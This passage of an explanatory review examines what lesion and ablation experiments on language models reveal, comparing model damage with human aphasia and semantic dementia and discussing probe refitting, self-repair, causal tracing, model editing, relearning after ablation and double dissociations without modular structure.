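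The same study produced the two types more reliably without damaging the models. The team averaged a model's activations on patients' transcripts, subtracted the average on healthy speakers' transcripts, and added the resulting direction to the residual stream while the intact model wrote. On new prompts, the classifier assigned 67 of 153 answers to the intended type, compared with one of 139 when the same models were lesioned. The models evidently represent something about how these patients talk and can imitate it, so an aphasic-sounding answer is not enough to show that a model has lost an ability.

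### The errors that follow unselected damage

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, damaged a model without searching for aphasic output. They used LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B, which can name pictures, and added noise to one of its 40 layers at a time:

*new weight = old weight × (1 + random number)*

The random numbers average zero. The team varied the spread of these numbers and the share of the layer's weights they changed, which ranged between 10% and 90%. They then gave the model clinical picture-naming and sentence-completion tests.

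With 10 to 20% of the weights changed and little noise, nearly all of the model's answers were still correct. At 30 to 50%, the most common errors were semantically related words, such as "goat" for a picture of a sheep, and real words with no evident link to the picture. From 60% upwards, the model increasingly gave no response.

We can't tell from these figures how often the coarse category survived, because the scoring also counted a word as a semantic error if it was only associated with the target or shared its use. Some semantic errors, such as "goat", were in the right category, which might suggest graded specificity. But unrelated errors became common over the same range of severity.

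Errors of sound, such as "sheeb" for "sheep", were much rarer in the model than in patients. Fridriksson and colleagues suggest that this is because the model builds its output from tokens, while a speaker has to assemble a word from its sounds.

Roll and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They zeroed a random 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the weights in one matrix at a time, covering seven matrices in every layer of five models with about a billion parameters each. This gave 112,426 responses to TAB prompts. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the symptoms in each response and in 6,000 samples of speech from AphasiaBank, a clinical archive. A thousand of the speech samples came from healthy speakers and the rest from people with five types of aphasia.

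Every symptom on the list turned up in the damaged models, but in very different proportions.

| Symptom | Human speech | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

This comparison also has a selection problem. Most of the speakers are in the archive because they have aphasia, whereas the sweep includes many lesions that barely affected the model, and the table counts some output from intact models. That would lower the models' symptom rates and could explain part of the gap in the first three rows, but not why repetition loops were four times as common in the models.

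The way the models generated text could explain their loops. They always chose the most likely next token, which encourages loops, and Roll and colleagues acknowledge that the loops depend on this choice. The CLAMP study had to penalise repetition because several of its models looped on the Cinderella task even when undamaged.

A syndrome, though, is a set of symptoms that occur together, and the human and model texts differed just as much in which symptoms occurred together. Speech-language experts labelled 306 of the human texts and 255 of the model texts. Among the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms had a correlation above 0.2, compared with three among the model texts. A rule for recognising the classical syndromes matched 50 of the human texts and none of the model texts.

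The damaged models failed in a regular pattern, but it differed from the human one. The average symptom profiles of the Llama, Gemma and OLMo models had a similarity of about 0.94, where 1 means identical proportions. The main limitation is that the result may not extend to larger models. Zeroing parts of a single layer in a model with 7 billion parameters produced no detectable symptoms, and larger models need damage to several layers at once before their language breaks down.

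### Predicting brain damage from a model's errors

Fridriksson and colleagues argue for a human-like pattern in a different way, with what they call the Brain-LLM Unified Model (BLUM). They first fitted regressions to predict where a person's brain damage is from the mix of errors the person makes, using data from 214 stroke patients for naming and 184 for sentence completion. The regressions covered 24 brain regions and explained at most 26% of the variation in damage to a region.

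They then entered the damaged model's errors into these regressions, as they would a patient's, to predict a brain lesion. To check the prediction, they averaged the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's and correlated that average with the predicted lesion. As a baseline, they did the same with five patients drawn at random, 2,000 times for each way of damaging the model.

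The patients with matching errors beat the baseline in 67.1% of 1,987 conditions for picture naming and 68.3% of 2,228 for sentence completion. If matching on errors made no difference, both figures would be about 50%. The median rise in correlation was small, at 0.07 for naming and 0.08 for sentence completion.

It's doubtful that this result reveals much about the language model. The regressions were trained on the same patients who later served as matches, so for any mix of errors within the human range, they should predict lesions like those of patients with similar errors. Even an invented mix would probably beat the baseline more often than not. Fridriksson and colleagues argue that the method does not guarantee a match, but they had already excluded conditions in which the model made almost no errors, hardly ever responded, or made nearly all its errors in one category. The study lacks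 a control that uses invented error profiles that pass the same filter.

The layer that the team damaged also plays no part in the calculation, so the result can't show that the model's layers correspond to brain regions. For the same reason, the correspondence isn't shown by the finding that semantic errors and sound errors led to predicted damage in different sets of brain regions. The team concedes that this difference may come from the patients' data. As a better test, they propose starting from patients with different deficits and checking whether damaging different layers reproduces their errors. Two of the authors have a financial interest in companies that hold patents on the method.

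### Depth, attention and MLPs

In the sweep by Roll and colleagues, the kind of failure varied with the location of the damage. Lesions in the earliest layers were the most likely to produce short, simplified sentences and missing function words. Most symptoms of lost meaning also peaked in the first half of the model. False starts and errors of sound peaked about 60% of the way through, and lesions beyond about 70% had almost no effect.

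Roll and colleagues found the order surprising, because meaning and grammar seem more abstract than sound. They speculate that later layers handle the mechanics of producing text because they are closer to the output. In the noise experiment, semantic errors in picture naming also peaked when the damage was in the first half of the model, in layers 8 to 20 of 40. But that model's first five layers were unusually robust, whereas in the smaller models early damage did the most harm. The two experiments differ in model size, type of damage and task, so we can't tell which difference explains the mismatch.

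Attention and MLP lesions differed less than this. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of responses after attention lesions and 59.4% after MLP lesions. MLP lesions shifted the mix of symptoms towards unclear meaning, stock phrases and drifting off topic, while attention lesions did relatively more harm to fluency and word forms. The shift was statistically reliable and appeared in all five models, but it was small, at 2.2 percentage points for unclear meaning. In people, by contrast, types of aphasia differ clearly in both the number and the mix of symptoms. These results do not support treating attention as a model's Broca's area and MLPs as its Wernicke's area, and Roll and colleagues warn against doing so.

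### A human disorder as a template

Roll and colleagues and the CLAMP study disagree less than their headline findings suggest. Roll and colleagues also found lesions whose effects resemble particular types of aphasia when they searched for them. The CLAMP study agrees with their caution and uses the clinical types only as labels for output. Its tests on new prompts, like the sweep, suggest broad damage to language rather than distinct syndromes.

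A human disorder is still useful as a source of tests. Clinical batteries separate kinds of error that an accuracy score combines, and patients show which abilities can fail while others survive. But the disorder is a poor guide to where those abilities are in a model, and a resemblance means little if researchers chose the lesion because of it. The resemblance would mean much more if they fixed the lesion before seeing the test answers, the pattern held on new prompts, and the model kept the abilities that patients keep. None of the four studies has produced a Broca-like or Wernicke-like lesion that meets all of these conditions.

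Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasia syndromes probably depend on how the human brain learns and processes language. If aphasia were what happens to any damaged language system, the models should have shown the same combinations of symptoms, and they mostly did not. The conclusion is tentative because the models were small and never had to speak aloud, but it is a reason not to assume that a model will lose its knowledge in the order that patients do.

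## When does an ablation result mislead about location?

An ablation can lower a model's score on bird questions, spare tool questions and do more harm than a random control, yet still mislead about where the model holds the concept of birds. Zero ablation can push the model off-distribution, and outlier neurons can make the damage look specific, but better replacement values and controls largely fix both problems. Other problems are harder to fix. The ablation may not have removed the concept, or later parts of the model may have compensated for the damage. Other tests of location may disagree with the ablation, and the concept may return after further training. Even a clean double dissociation can come from a system with no separate parts for the two abilities.

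### The concept was not removed

Researchers often look for a concept by training a linear probe and ablating the direction it finds. If the model's performance falls, they conclude that the model needs the information, and if performance holds, they conclude that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested this assumption by training a new probe on the ablated activations, and found that the information was almost always still there.

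Most of the experiments use small models trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far (its parity). In a four-layer transformer, the probe for bracket depth scored 1.000 both before the ablation and when refitted after it. In a Mamba model, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention, the parity probe scored 0.987 before and 0.988 after. The refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original score in 58 of 60 runs.

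A vector of two numbers is enough to show how this happens. Let *y* be 1 for texts about birds and −1 for other texts, and suppose the model writes *y* twice, so that *h* = (*y*, *y*). If the probe reads only the first number, its direction is *w* = (1, 0), and projecting that direction out gives

*h′ = h − (h·w)w = (0, y)*

The old probe now fails, but a new one can read *y* from the second number without error. The model fails at the task if later layers use the first number, but does as well as before if they use the second. The information about *y* survives in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the model needs it.

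A probe that weighted the two numbers equally would have removed both copies. In real models the copies differ in size and noise, so the direction that best separates bird texts from other texts usually captures only part of the difference between them, and projecting it out leaves the rest. This weakens the argument for ablating directions rather than neurons, because a direction can cover many neurons and still miss most of the ways they represent a concept.

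Behavioural tests alone can't show whether an erasure left a copy of the concept behind. Geiger and colleagues count an erasure as successful if the model shows the expected deficit and otherwise behaves normally. A model whose later layers used only the first number would pass this test even if the second number still held a perfect copy of *y*.

Jiang's remedy is iterative nullspace projection:

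1. Train a probe and project out its direction.
2. Train a new probe on what remains, and project out its direction too.
3. Repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing.

The researcher then deletes all of these directions at once in the running model. The control deletes equally many random directions. Jiang measures the damage as

*relative loss = (intact accuracy − ablated accuracy) ÷ (intact accuracy − accuracy from guessing)*

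Guessing parity gives 50%, so a fall from 100% to 60% is a relative loss of 0.8.

This stricter test reversed the conclusion. On parity and on a task that tracks rearrangements of three items, deleting a single direction from the small models lowered performance by at most 4.9%, which made the information seem unimportant. Deleting the full set of directions lowered it by between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, compared with at most 0.039 for random directions. Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models on parity. Deleting the full set lowered performance by 0.71 in Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by 0.024 and 0.013.

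We don't know whether the same reversal would occur for concepts like birds in large models. Even in the pretrained models Jiang used, the removal was incomplete. Only 4 of 16 runs reached chance level within the limit of 256 directions, a third of the dimensions in a layer. The losses on parity are therefore probably too low, and they varied widely between training runs. On bracket depth, deleting 256 random directions caused a loss of as much as 0.418 in Pythia-160M, which makes a clear comparison difficult.

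The method also removes only what a linear probe can detect. In one run of the small Mamba model, deleting 23 directions reduced a new parity probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to chance, but the model's own accuracy did not fall. One possible explanation is that the model encodes parity non-linearly.

Ablation may do the most harm at a different layer from the one where a probe is most accurate. In Pythia-160M, a probe for bracket depth was most accurate at layer 11, but ablating the probe's direction did the most harm at layer 7. A null result also means little if the activations barely vary along the ablated direction. In Mamba-130M, activations varied no more along the parity direction than along a random one, so removing it could hardly have had an effect.

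### The model compensates

Even when an ablation removes everything a unit contributes, the model may still do well because later units change their outputs. This is self-repair. To measure it, researchers compare what a unit adds directly to the logit of the right token (its raw score, before the model converts scores into probabilities) with how far that logit falls when they ablate the unit:

*self-repair = change in the logit − change in the unit's direct contribution*

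*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who looked only at the output would underestimate the head's contribution by more than half.

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small when it completed sentences about Mary and John. Three heads copy the right name to the output, and ablating them changes what other heads do. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two heads that normally push down the score of the name the model is about to predict. With the copying heads ablated, these two have less to push down, so they lower the score less. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that whole attention layers could also compensate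 for one another. This surprised them because the models were trained without dropout, which disables random units during training and so encourages redundancy.

Rushing and Nanda then tested single heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several families of models. It was incomplete on average, but it varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction. They estimated that perhaps 30% of self-repair comes from a rescaling step before the output, which divides the residual stream by its size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions are larger after the division than they would have been with the head intact. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

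Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that the apparent repair is opposition that was already there. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two core neurons that carried just over half of the model's preference for the right verdict on true-or-false statements. Instead of simply removing this signal, they varied it. At a dose of 1, the core neurons keep their normal activations. At 0, they take the midpoint between their activations on the true and false versions of the statement, and at −1 they take their activations on the opposite version. The contributions of later units to the right verdict followed nearly straight lines:

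*contribution = baseline + slope × dose*

Suppose a later neuron has a baseline of 0.1 and a slope of −0.3 with respect to the core signal. In the intact model, where the core signal is 1, the neuron contributes −0.2, working against the right answer. When the core signal disappears, it contributes 0.1. The neuron still responds to the core signal in the same way, even though the change looks like a backup switching on in response to the damage. A true backup would contribute nothing extra until the core signal fell below some level.

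Of the 81 later units in the study, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses. But the study covers only one task, and all the candidate units promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood, so opposition may be less common among other units.

The idea of a dose also shows how much ordinary ablations can differ. Take the bird neuron with an activation of 5.1 on bird texts and 4.9 on others. On a bird text, the formula is

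*dose = 2 × (5.0 − inserted value) ÷ (4.9 − 5.1)*

Inserting 5.0 gives a dose of 0, which removes the signal, but inserting 0 gives a dose of −50, far outside the range in which Ahmad and colleagues found straight lines. If few of the reference texts are about birds and the mean is 4.902, mean ablation gives a dose of −0.98, which almost completely swaps in the value for non-bird texts instead of removing the signal.

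The amount of self-repair can also depend on the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the Mary and John task and divided the compensation into three parts:

*harm at the output = contribution removed − released suppression − backup response − rescaling*

Released suppression comes from the heads that normally push down the predicted name, and the backup response is the net change in all other unablated heads and MLPs. Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of compensation, including 0.32 from released suppression and 0.51 from the backup response.

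They then compared six Pythia models after removing the same contribution, 0.5 logits, from each. The table gives the smallest and largest models.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression in the intact model (logits) | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Share of the loss left after released suppression | 27% | nearly 90% |
| Harm at the output (logits) | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The smaller model did slightly better after the ablation, while most of the damage remained in the larger one, partly because the smaller model had more suppression to release. The same trend appeared in the OPT family of models. If the trend extends to other tasks, ablation will underestimate a unit's importance most severely in small models, where researchers have done much of the work on locating concepts. Differences in ablation results between small and large models may also reflect compensation rather than how the models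 store information.

A researcher can measure this compensation by holding later units at their normal outputs during the ablation. Gupta and colleagues did this for selected backup heads and found that the heads' responses protected the answer at every model size. It also helps to check whether later units respond to the lost information or only to the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in an image model with disturbances of the same size and location that were unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

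Compensation by later units could distort the order in which categories fail. If those units restored more of the lost signal for "animal" than for "canary", the coarse category would seem more robust even if the ablation removed equal amounts of both signals.

### Other tests of location disagree

Much research on model editing relies on the idea that if a fact is stored in one place, changing that place should change the fact. Researchers usually look for the place with causal tracing, which reverses the logic of ablation. They first add noise to the name in a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle". They then restore the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

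Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where editing works. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and tried to replace each fact with a false one by editing the MLP weights in one layer at a time. At layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). In most other layers, the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

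Part of the reason may be that the average edit success score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the team found the same lack of relationship with other editing methods and measures of success, so the high scores are unlikely to fully explain it.

The two tests also measure different things. Tracing identifies activations that carry enough information to restore an answer, while editing tests which weights can be changed to override it. An edit at layer 6 changes what every later layer receives, so it can work even if the model normally retrieves the fact at layer 18. Hase and colleagues therefore showed that tracing is a poor guide to editing, but not that it misidentifies where information passes.

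Conversely, a successful edit is equally weak evidence for a location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) presents a case where the evidence at first looked strong. Wang and Veitch used probes to find the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction to these heads' outputs made the model's answers more truthful. The same procedure was much less effective with 16 random heads.

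They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads instead of calculating it from average activations. With these stronger edits, the random heads were often as effective as the selected ones, which kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores. Both sets came close to the results of fine-tuning the model for truthfulness without limiting changes to a few heads. Of 24 randomly chosen heads, five matched the fine-tuned model when edited alone, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The original difference between selected and random heads came largely from the simple edit, which used the same activations as the probes.

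A trained edit can use a head to influence later layers whatever the head normally does. This seriously weakens any claim that a unit holds a concept because changing the unit produces the right behaviour. Ablation with a fixed replacement value is less exposed to this problem, because nobody trains the replacement to produce a particular result. The problem returns when a researcher searches through many ablations for one with the desired effect, as in the search for aphasic-sounding lesions. It also affects the tests that switched on entity neurons at whichever strength worked best. A fair control for those tests would give other neurons the same choice of strengths.

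Newer results suggest that methods for finding a location agree more with one another than with editing results. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two ordinary language models with two diffusion models of the same size. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills in some at each step, using the text on both sides. In both kinds of model, causal tracing pointed to MLPs in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, such as "Messi" in "Lionel Messi". A score based on activations and gradients pointed to the same site in the diffusion models, and ablating MLPs gave a consistent result.

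Editing worked best in roughly the same region, though the most effective layers only partly overlapped with the traced ones. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by testing them. Their results concern averages over many facts, so they don't contradict those of Hase and colleagues. Early and middle MLPs can be the best place to edit facts in general even if tracing a single fact doesn't help find the best layer for editing it.

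The location of a single fact may not even be stable under rewording. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers:

| Prompt to be completed with "Paris" | Layer found by tracing |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

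For the Space Needle, the layer with the largest effect moved between 14 and 18 across prompts. These few examples were chosen to demonstrate a software tool, so they don't show how common the problem is. If several layers have nearly equal effects, the top-ranked layer could change from prompt to prompt while the overall pattern stays similar. Researchers who locate a concept from one wording can't rule this out, so they should trace several wordings and report the spread.

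### The concept returns after further training

A model can often relearn what it lost in an ablation. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez fine-tuned three small models to label the names of people, places and organisations. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently the neurons responded to place names than to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. They then retrained the damaged models on the same task.

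The F1 score below combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its labels that are right, and runs from 0 to 1. It covers every kind of name.

| Model and pruned neurons | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs of retraining | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
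| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered nearly all of its performance in two epochs, or passes through the training data. Place names returned mostly in earlier layers than before, often in neurons that had already responded to similar concepts. These neurons then responded to both old and new concepts.

The experiment shows that models can reorganise, but it provides little evidence about where the concept was. Zeroing half of DistilBERT's neurons destroyed its ability to label any kind of name, so the ablation was far from selective. In DistilGPT2, zeroing random neurons did more harm than zeroing those chosen for place names. The retraining data also contained many place names, so the models could have learned the concept afresh.

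In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) tried ten times to remove deception from DistilGPT-2. Kapelko defines deception as giving a false statement when a prompt asks for one. Each cycle used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more active on 1,000 false statements than on 1,000 true ones. Kapelko ablated up to 50 of these features, then trained the model on the false statements. The deception score fell after every ablation and recovered during every round of training. Over the ten cycles, the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5.

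Kapelko interprets the recovery as evidence that deception is spread through the model and entangled with its general language ability. The evidence for this is weak. The training taught the model the behaviour the ablation was meant to remove, so the behaviour would be likely to return even if the ablation had removed it completely. Most of the rise in perplexity came during training, so training on nothing but false statements may have caused it. Kapelko acknowledges that the study lacks a control with random features, but it would also need a control with the same training and no ablation. The deception score compares feature activations and does not measure how often the model's answers are false.

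A concept's return after retraining doesn't generally show that the ablation targeted the wrong place, because the model can learn the concept again, perhaps using different neurons. The return is more informative when the retraining didn't teach the concept. Suppose we retrain a model on a text about canaries that never mentions their colour. If the model then answers "yellow" again when asked their colour, the ablation had probably blocked access to this knowledge rather than removed it.

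Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a similar test, and more than half of the original accuracy returned even though their retraining text excluded the answers. A further control would be to retrain a similar model that never learned the concept in the same way. If the edited model improved much faster than this control model, it probably still contained some information about the concept.

### Separate deficits without separate parts

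All of these failures can occur because an experiment measured the wrong thing, but people can also draw the wrong conclusion from correct measurements. For example, even a double dissociation doesn't establish that the system has a separate part for each ability.

David Plaut showed this in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995). He damaged a small neural network that read words by first working out their meanings. The same units and connections handled both concrete and abstract words. The network had a direct pathway from letters to meanings, and clean-up connections that pulled an inaccurate meaning towards the nearest one the network had learned.

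Damage to the direct pathway impaired abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up connections impaired concrete words more. Concrete words had more features in their meanings for the clean-up connections to work with. These connections could therefore correct a concrete word when its early processing was poor, but the network also came to depend on them more for concrete words. The two kinds of damage affected different stages of processing, and both kinds of word went through both stages. Someone who saw only the scores might have wrongly inferred that one part of the network handled concrete words and another handled abstract ones.

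Plaut also compared many random lesions of the same type and size. Their effects on concrete and abstract words varied from one lesion to the next, so one or two damaged networks could show an atypical pattern. This matters for language models because researchers can test thousands of ablations and report the most selective. To guard against chance, they should show the full range of results and repeat the chosen ablation on new questions.

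Neuropsychologists often make a more basic assumption, called locality, that damage to one part of a system leaves the other parts working as before. In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (1994), Martha Farah argued that this is unlikely in a system whose parts constantly influence one another.

One of her examples was a network she had built with James McClelland, in which some units represented what things look like and others represented what they are for. No part of the network was reserved for living things, but knowledge of them depended mostly on the visual units and was impaired when those units were damaged. The damage also impaired knowledge of what living things do or are used for, because the undamaged functional units had relied on support from the visual ones. The network appeared to have lost a category because it had lost one type of information.

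Language models don't satisfy locality either. But in a model, unlike in a patient, researchers can hold later units at their normal outputs to measure how much of a deficit comes from those units' response to the damage.

Ablation can mislead even in a system that engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others.

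No transistor on the chip is dedicated to a game. Each does a small part of a general operation, such as adding two numbers, and removing it breaks any game that needs that operation. So if only *Donkey Kong* fails when a transistor is removed, the transistor still isn't specific to *Donkey Kong*, though the usual logic of lesion studies would imply that it is. In the same way, neurons that a model needs for bird questions but not tool questions might perform a general step that only the bird questions require.

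The comparison between the chip and a language model is limited. The chip reads its games from memory, so disabling transistors damages only the machinery that runs them, and no game can change the chip's wiring. A language model's weights hold both its knowledge and the procedures for using it, so training can produce a neuron for a single entity.

Ablation alone can't distinguish a unit that represents canaries from one that performs a more general step. Replacing the unit's activation on a canary prompt with its activation on a robin prompt provides better evidence, because if the unit only performed a general step, the swap would not make the model give the right answers for robins.

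### Checks for each failure

Each failure has a check that could have revealed it, and most of these are inexpensive compared with the original experiment.

| Possible failure | Check | Result that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is still present | Train a new probe on the ablated activations | The new probe works as well as the old one |
| Later units compensate | Hold those units at their normal outputs | The ablation does much more harm |
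| Other tests disagree | Vary the wording and method, and train the same edit for random units | The location moves, or random units work as well |
| The concept returns | Retrain without the test answers | The model recovers answers it was not taught |
| The deficits don't reflect separate parts | Show all lesions, test new tasks and swap activations | The pattern is rare, or the swap has no matching effect |

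*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* retested four popular findings under stricter controls in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. It chose units and settings on one set of data and tested them on another, made intervention sizes comparable between models, and added control directions or shuffled data. Some of the findings held up much better than others.

The clearest failure involved steering, which makes a concept more prominent by adding its direction to the residual stream. Steering seemed to become more effective as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the same raw strength changed the stream by 12% to 27% of its size, depending on the model. Correcting the strength, the measure of success, or the choice of layer and strength was enough to remove the trend. Steering still had a reliable effect at every model size tested, and a moderate increase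 with size remains possible.

In the audit, clamping the single neuron most selective for a concept damaged the output instead of making the model talk about the concept. In one representative model, such a neuron's activations on its own concept and on others differed by about six standard deviations in the data used to choose it, but by only about two in new data. The entity neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, could restore answers about one person or place. The audit doesn't refute that result, because the experiments used different models, selection methods and tests, but it does show that testing on new data is essential.

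All 17 models had neurons that tracked the size of a number. The selection method determined whether the researchers found neurons that responded most to one preferred number or neurons whose response rose or fell steadily as numbers grew. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with number found only the steady type, because a neuron whose response peaks in the middle of the range can't score high on that measure.

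The ablation evidence was fragile too, because it depended on how the neurons were ranked. When the study ranked them by activation times gradient, the double dissociation between Chinese and English held in full in only 5 of the 17 models. When it ranked them by activation alone in nine models, each half of the dissociation held in seven, so English was no longer clearly the weaker half. These ablations replaced activations with zero, and the paper suggests that mean ablation and larger test sets would make the results more secure.

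The only finding that held in every model was that a linear probe could estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the activations. The paper notes that this test requires no intervention and no choice of single neurons, which removes many opportunities for error. But a probe shows only what the activations contain, so this result does not locate anything the models depend on.

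## Why might coarse categories outlast fine ones?

People with semantic dementia usually still know that something is an animal after they have forgotten that it is a canary. Researchers have tried to explain this order with small neural networks. One explanation is that the brain represents canaries and robins in similar ways, so a small error is enough to confuse them. Another is that the brain keeps relearning as it loses tissue, and this relearning preserves the distinctions that apply to the most things. Only the first explanation predicts the same order in an ablated language model, because the model doesn't relearn anything during the ablation.

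### What patients lose first

Semantic dementia gradually destroys the anterior (front) parts of the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. Patients lose the meanings of words and objects, but for a long time they keep fluent and grammatical speech, normal vision and good memory for recent events. For example, a patient asked about their comprehension may ask what comprehension is.

In 1975, Elizabeth Warrington described three patients who probably had semantic dementia, though the disease did not yet have that name. They lost the specific features of a meaning before the general ones (Silveri, 2025, *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*).

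Hodges, Graham and Patterson (1995), in *Charting the progression in semantic dementia*, followed a patient called JL for two years. At first, JL could list animals about as well as the weakest healthy people. He could still sort pictures into living and man-made things long after he had begun to struggle with finer sorts, such as by an animal's size or ferocity. Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, quote two series of answers from the 1995 study, which span a year and a half:

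| Picture | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | elephant | horse | horse | animal |
| Chicken | chicken | chicken | bird | animal |

The near miss ("horse") and the general names ("bird" and "animal") fit graded specificity. But JL's coarse knowledge also declined. *Charting the progression in semantic dementia* reports that JL made more cross-category errors as the disease advanced.

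*Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory* (Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, 2004) reports a similar order in 57 naming sessions with 15 patients. As naming got worse, patients more often gave no name, and somewhat more often gave a general one. Wrong names from the right domain, such as "dog" for a pig, became more common and then less common. Patients rarely gave a living thing the name of an object, or the reverse.

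A patient who fails to name a picture may still know a lot about what it shows, so the team also asked patients to sort pictures into groups. However severe their illness, patients were better at sorting pictures into living and man-made things than into finer groups, such as land, air and water creatures. But the comparison favoured the coarse sort, because guessing gets 50% correct with two groups and 33% with three.

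In *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, Rogers, Patterson and colleagues (2015) removed this advantage by using three groups in both the coarse and the fine sort. The coarse groups were animals, plants and man-made objects. Patients with semantic dementia still did better on the coarse sort.

The same experiments also separated the effects of familiarity and typicality, which often go together. Patients named familiar things, such as lions, much better than less familiar ones, such as panthers. Familiarity made no difference to sorting, presumably because putting a panther with the land animals doesn't require telling it from a lion. Typicality did affect sorting. On the finer sort, patients correctly placed 91% of typical and moderately typical items but only 64% of atypical ones, compared with 98% for healthy people. These figures leave out six items, such as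 penguins and bats, whose group was debatable.

Evidence from healthy people counts against the explanation that coarse questions are simply easier, at least for part of the range. Healthy people are faster and more accurate at classifying a picture as a bird than as an animal, whereas patients with semantic dementia show the opposite pattern, so the disease changes which question is harder. This argument does not extend to the finest level, because even healthy people take longer to classify a typical bird as a robin than as a bird.

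The coarse advantage also appears outside semantic dementia. Rogers and colleagues (2015) also tested ten people whose trouble with meaning followed a stroke, and they too sorted better at the coarse level. The team believes these patients still have the knowledge but can't control its use. When the groups had to list as many examples of a category as they could, only the patients with dementia were worse, compared with healthy people, at listing birds and boats than at listing animals and vehicles.

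Drawings show what a partly lost concept looks like. Anand and colleagues asked 19 patients to draw things from their names. One patient began drawing the duck with four legs as the disease progressed, and another's cat and horse became hard to tell apart. The patients drew different animals, and the study mainly describes examples, so it can't show how often each feature disappears.

### The hub-and-spoke account

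The most influential explanation of why the disease affects all kinds of knowledge is the hub-and-spoke account. In this account, different areas of the brain, the spokes, hold what we know about how a robin looks, sounds and moves and what people say about it. A hub in the anterior temporal lobes links the spokes and produces similar patterns of activity for things that are similar overall, which lets us treat a robin and a stork as the same kind of thing despite their different sizes, shapes and colours. Damage to the hub should therefore impair knowledge of both living and man-made things, whether a test uses words or pictures. In one rival account, the areas connect directly without a hub, and in another, which Silveri mentions, the information comes together in the parietal lobes, further back in the brain.

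### A network that confuses neighbours

Rogers and colleagues (2004) implemented this account as a neural network. One group of units represented visual features, such as having limbs, and another represented names and statements, such as "canary" or "can fly". A hidden layer between them served as the hub. The hidden units acquired their roles in training instead of being assigned meanings in advance.

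The experiment had three steps:

1. The team invented 48 objects, with eight each of birds, mammals, fruits, vehicles, household objects and tools. Each category had a list of common features, which a member was likely to have, and a list of rarer ones, which set individual members apart.
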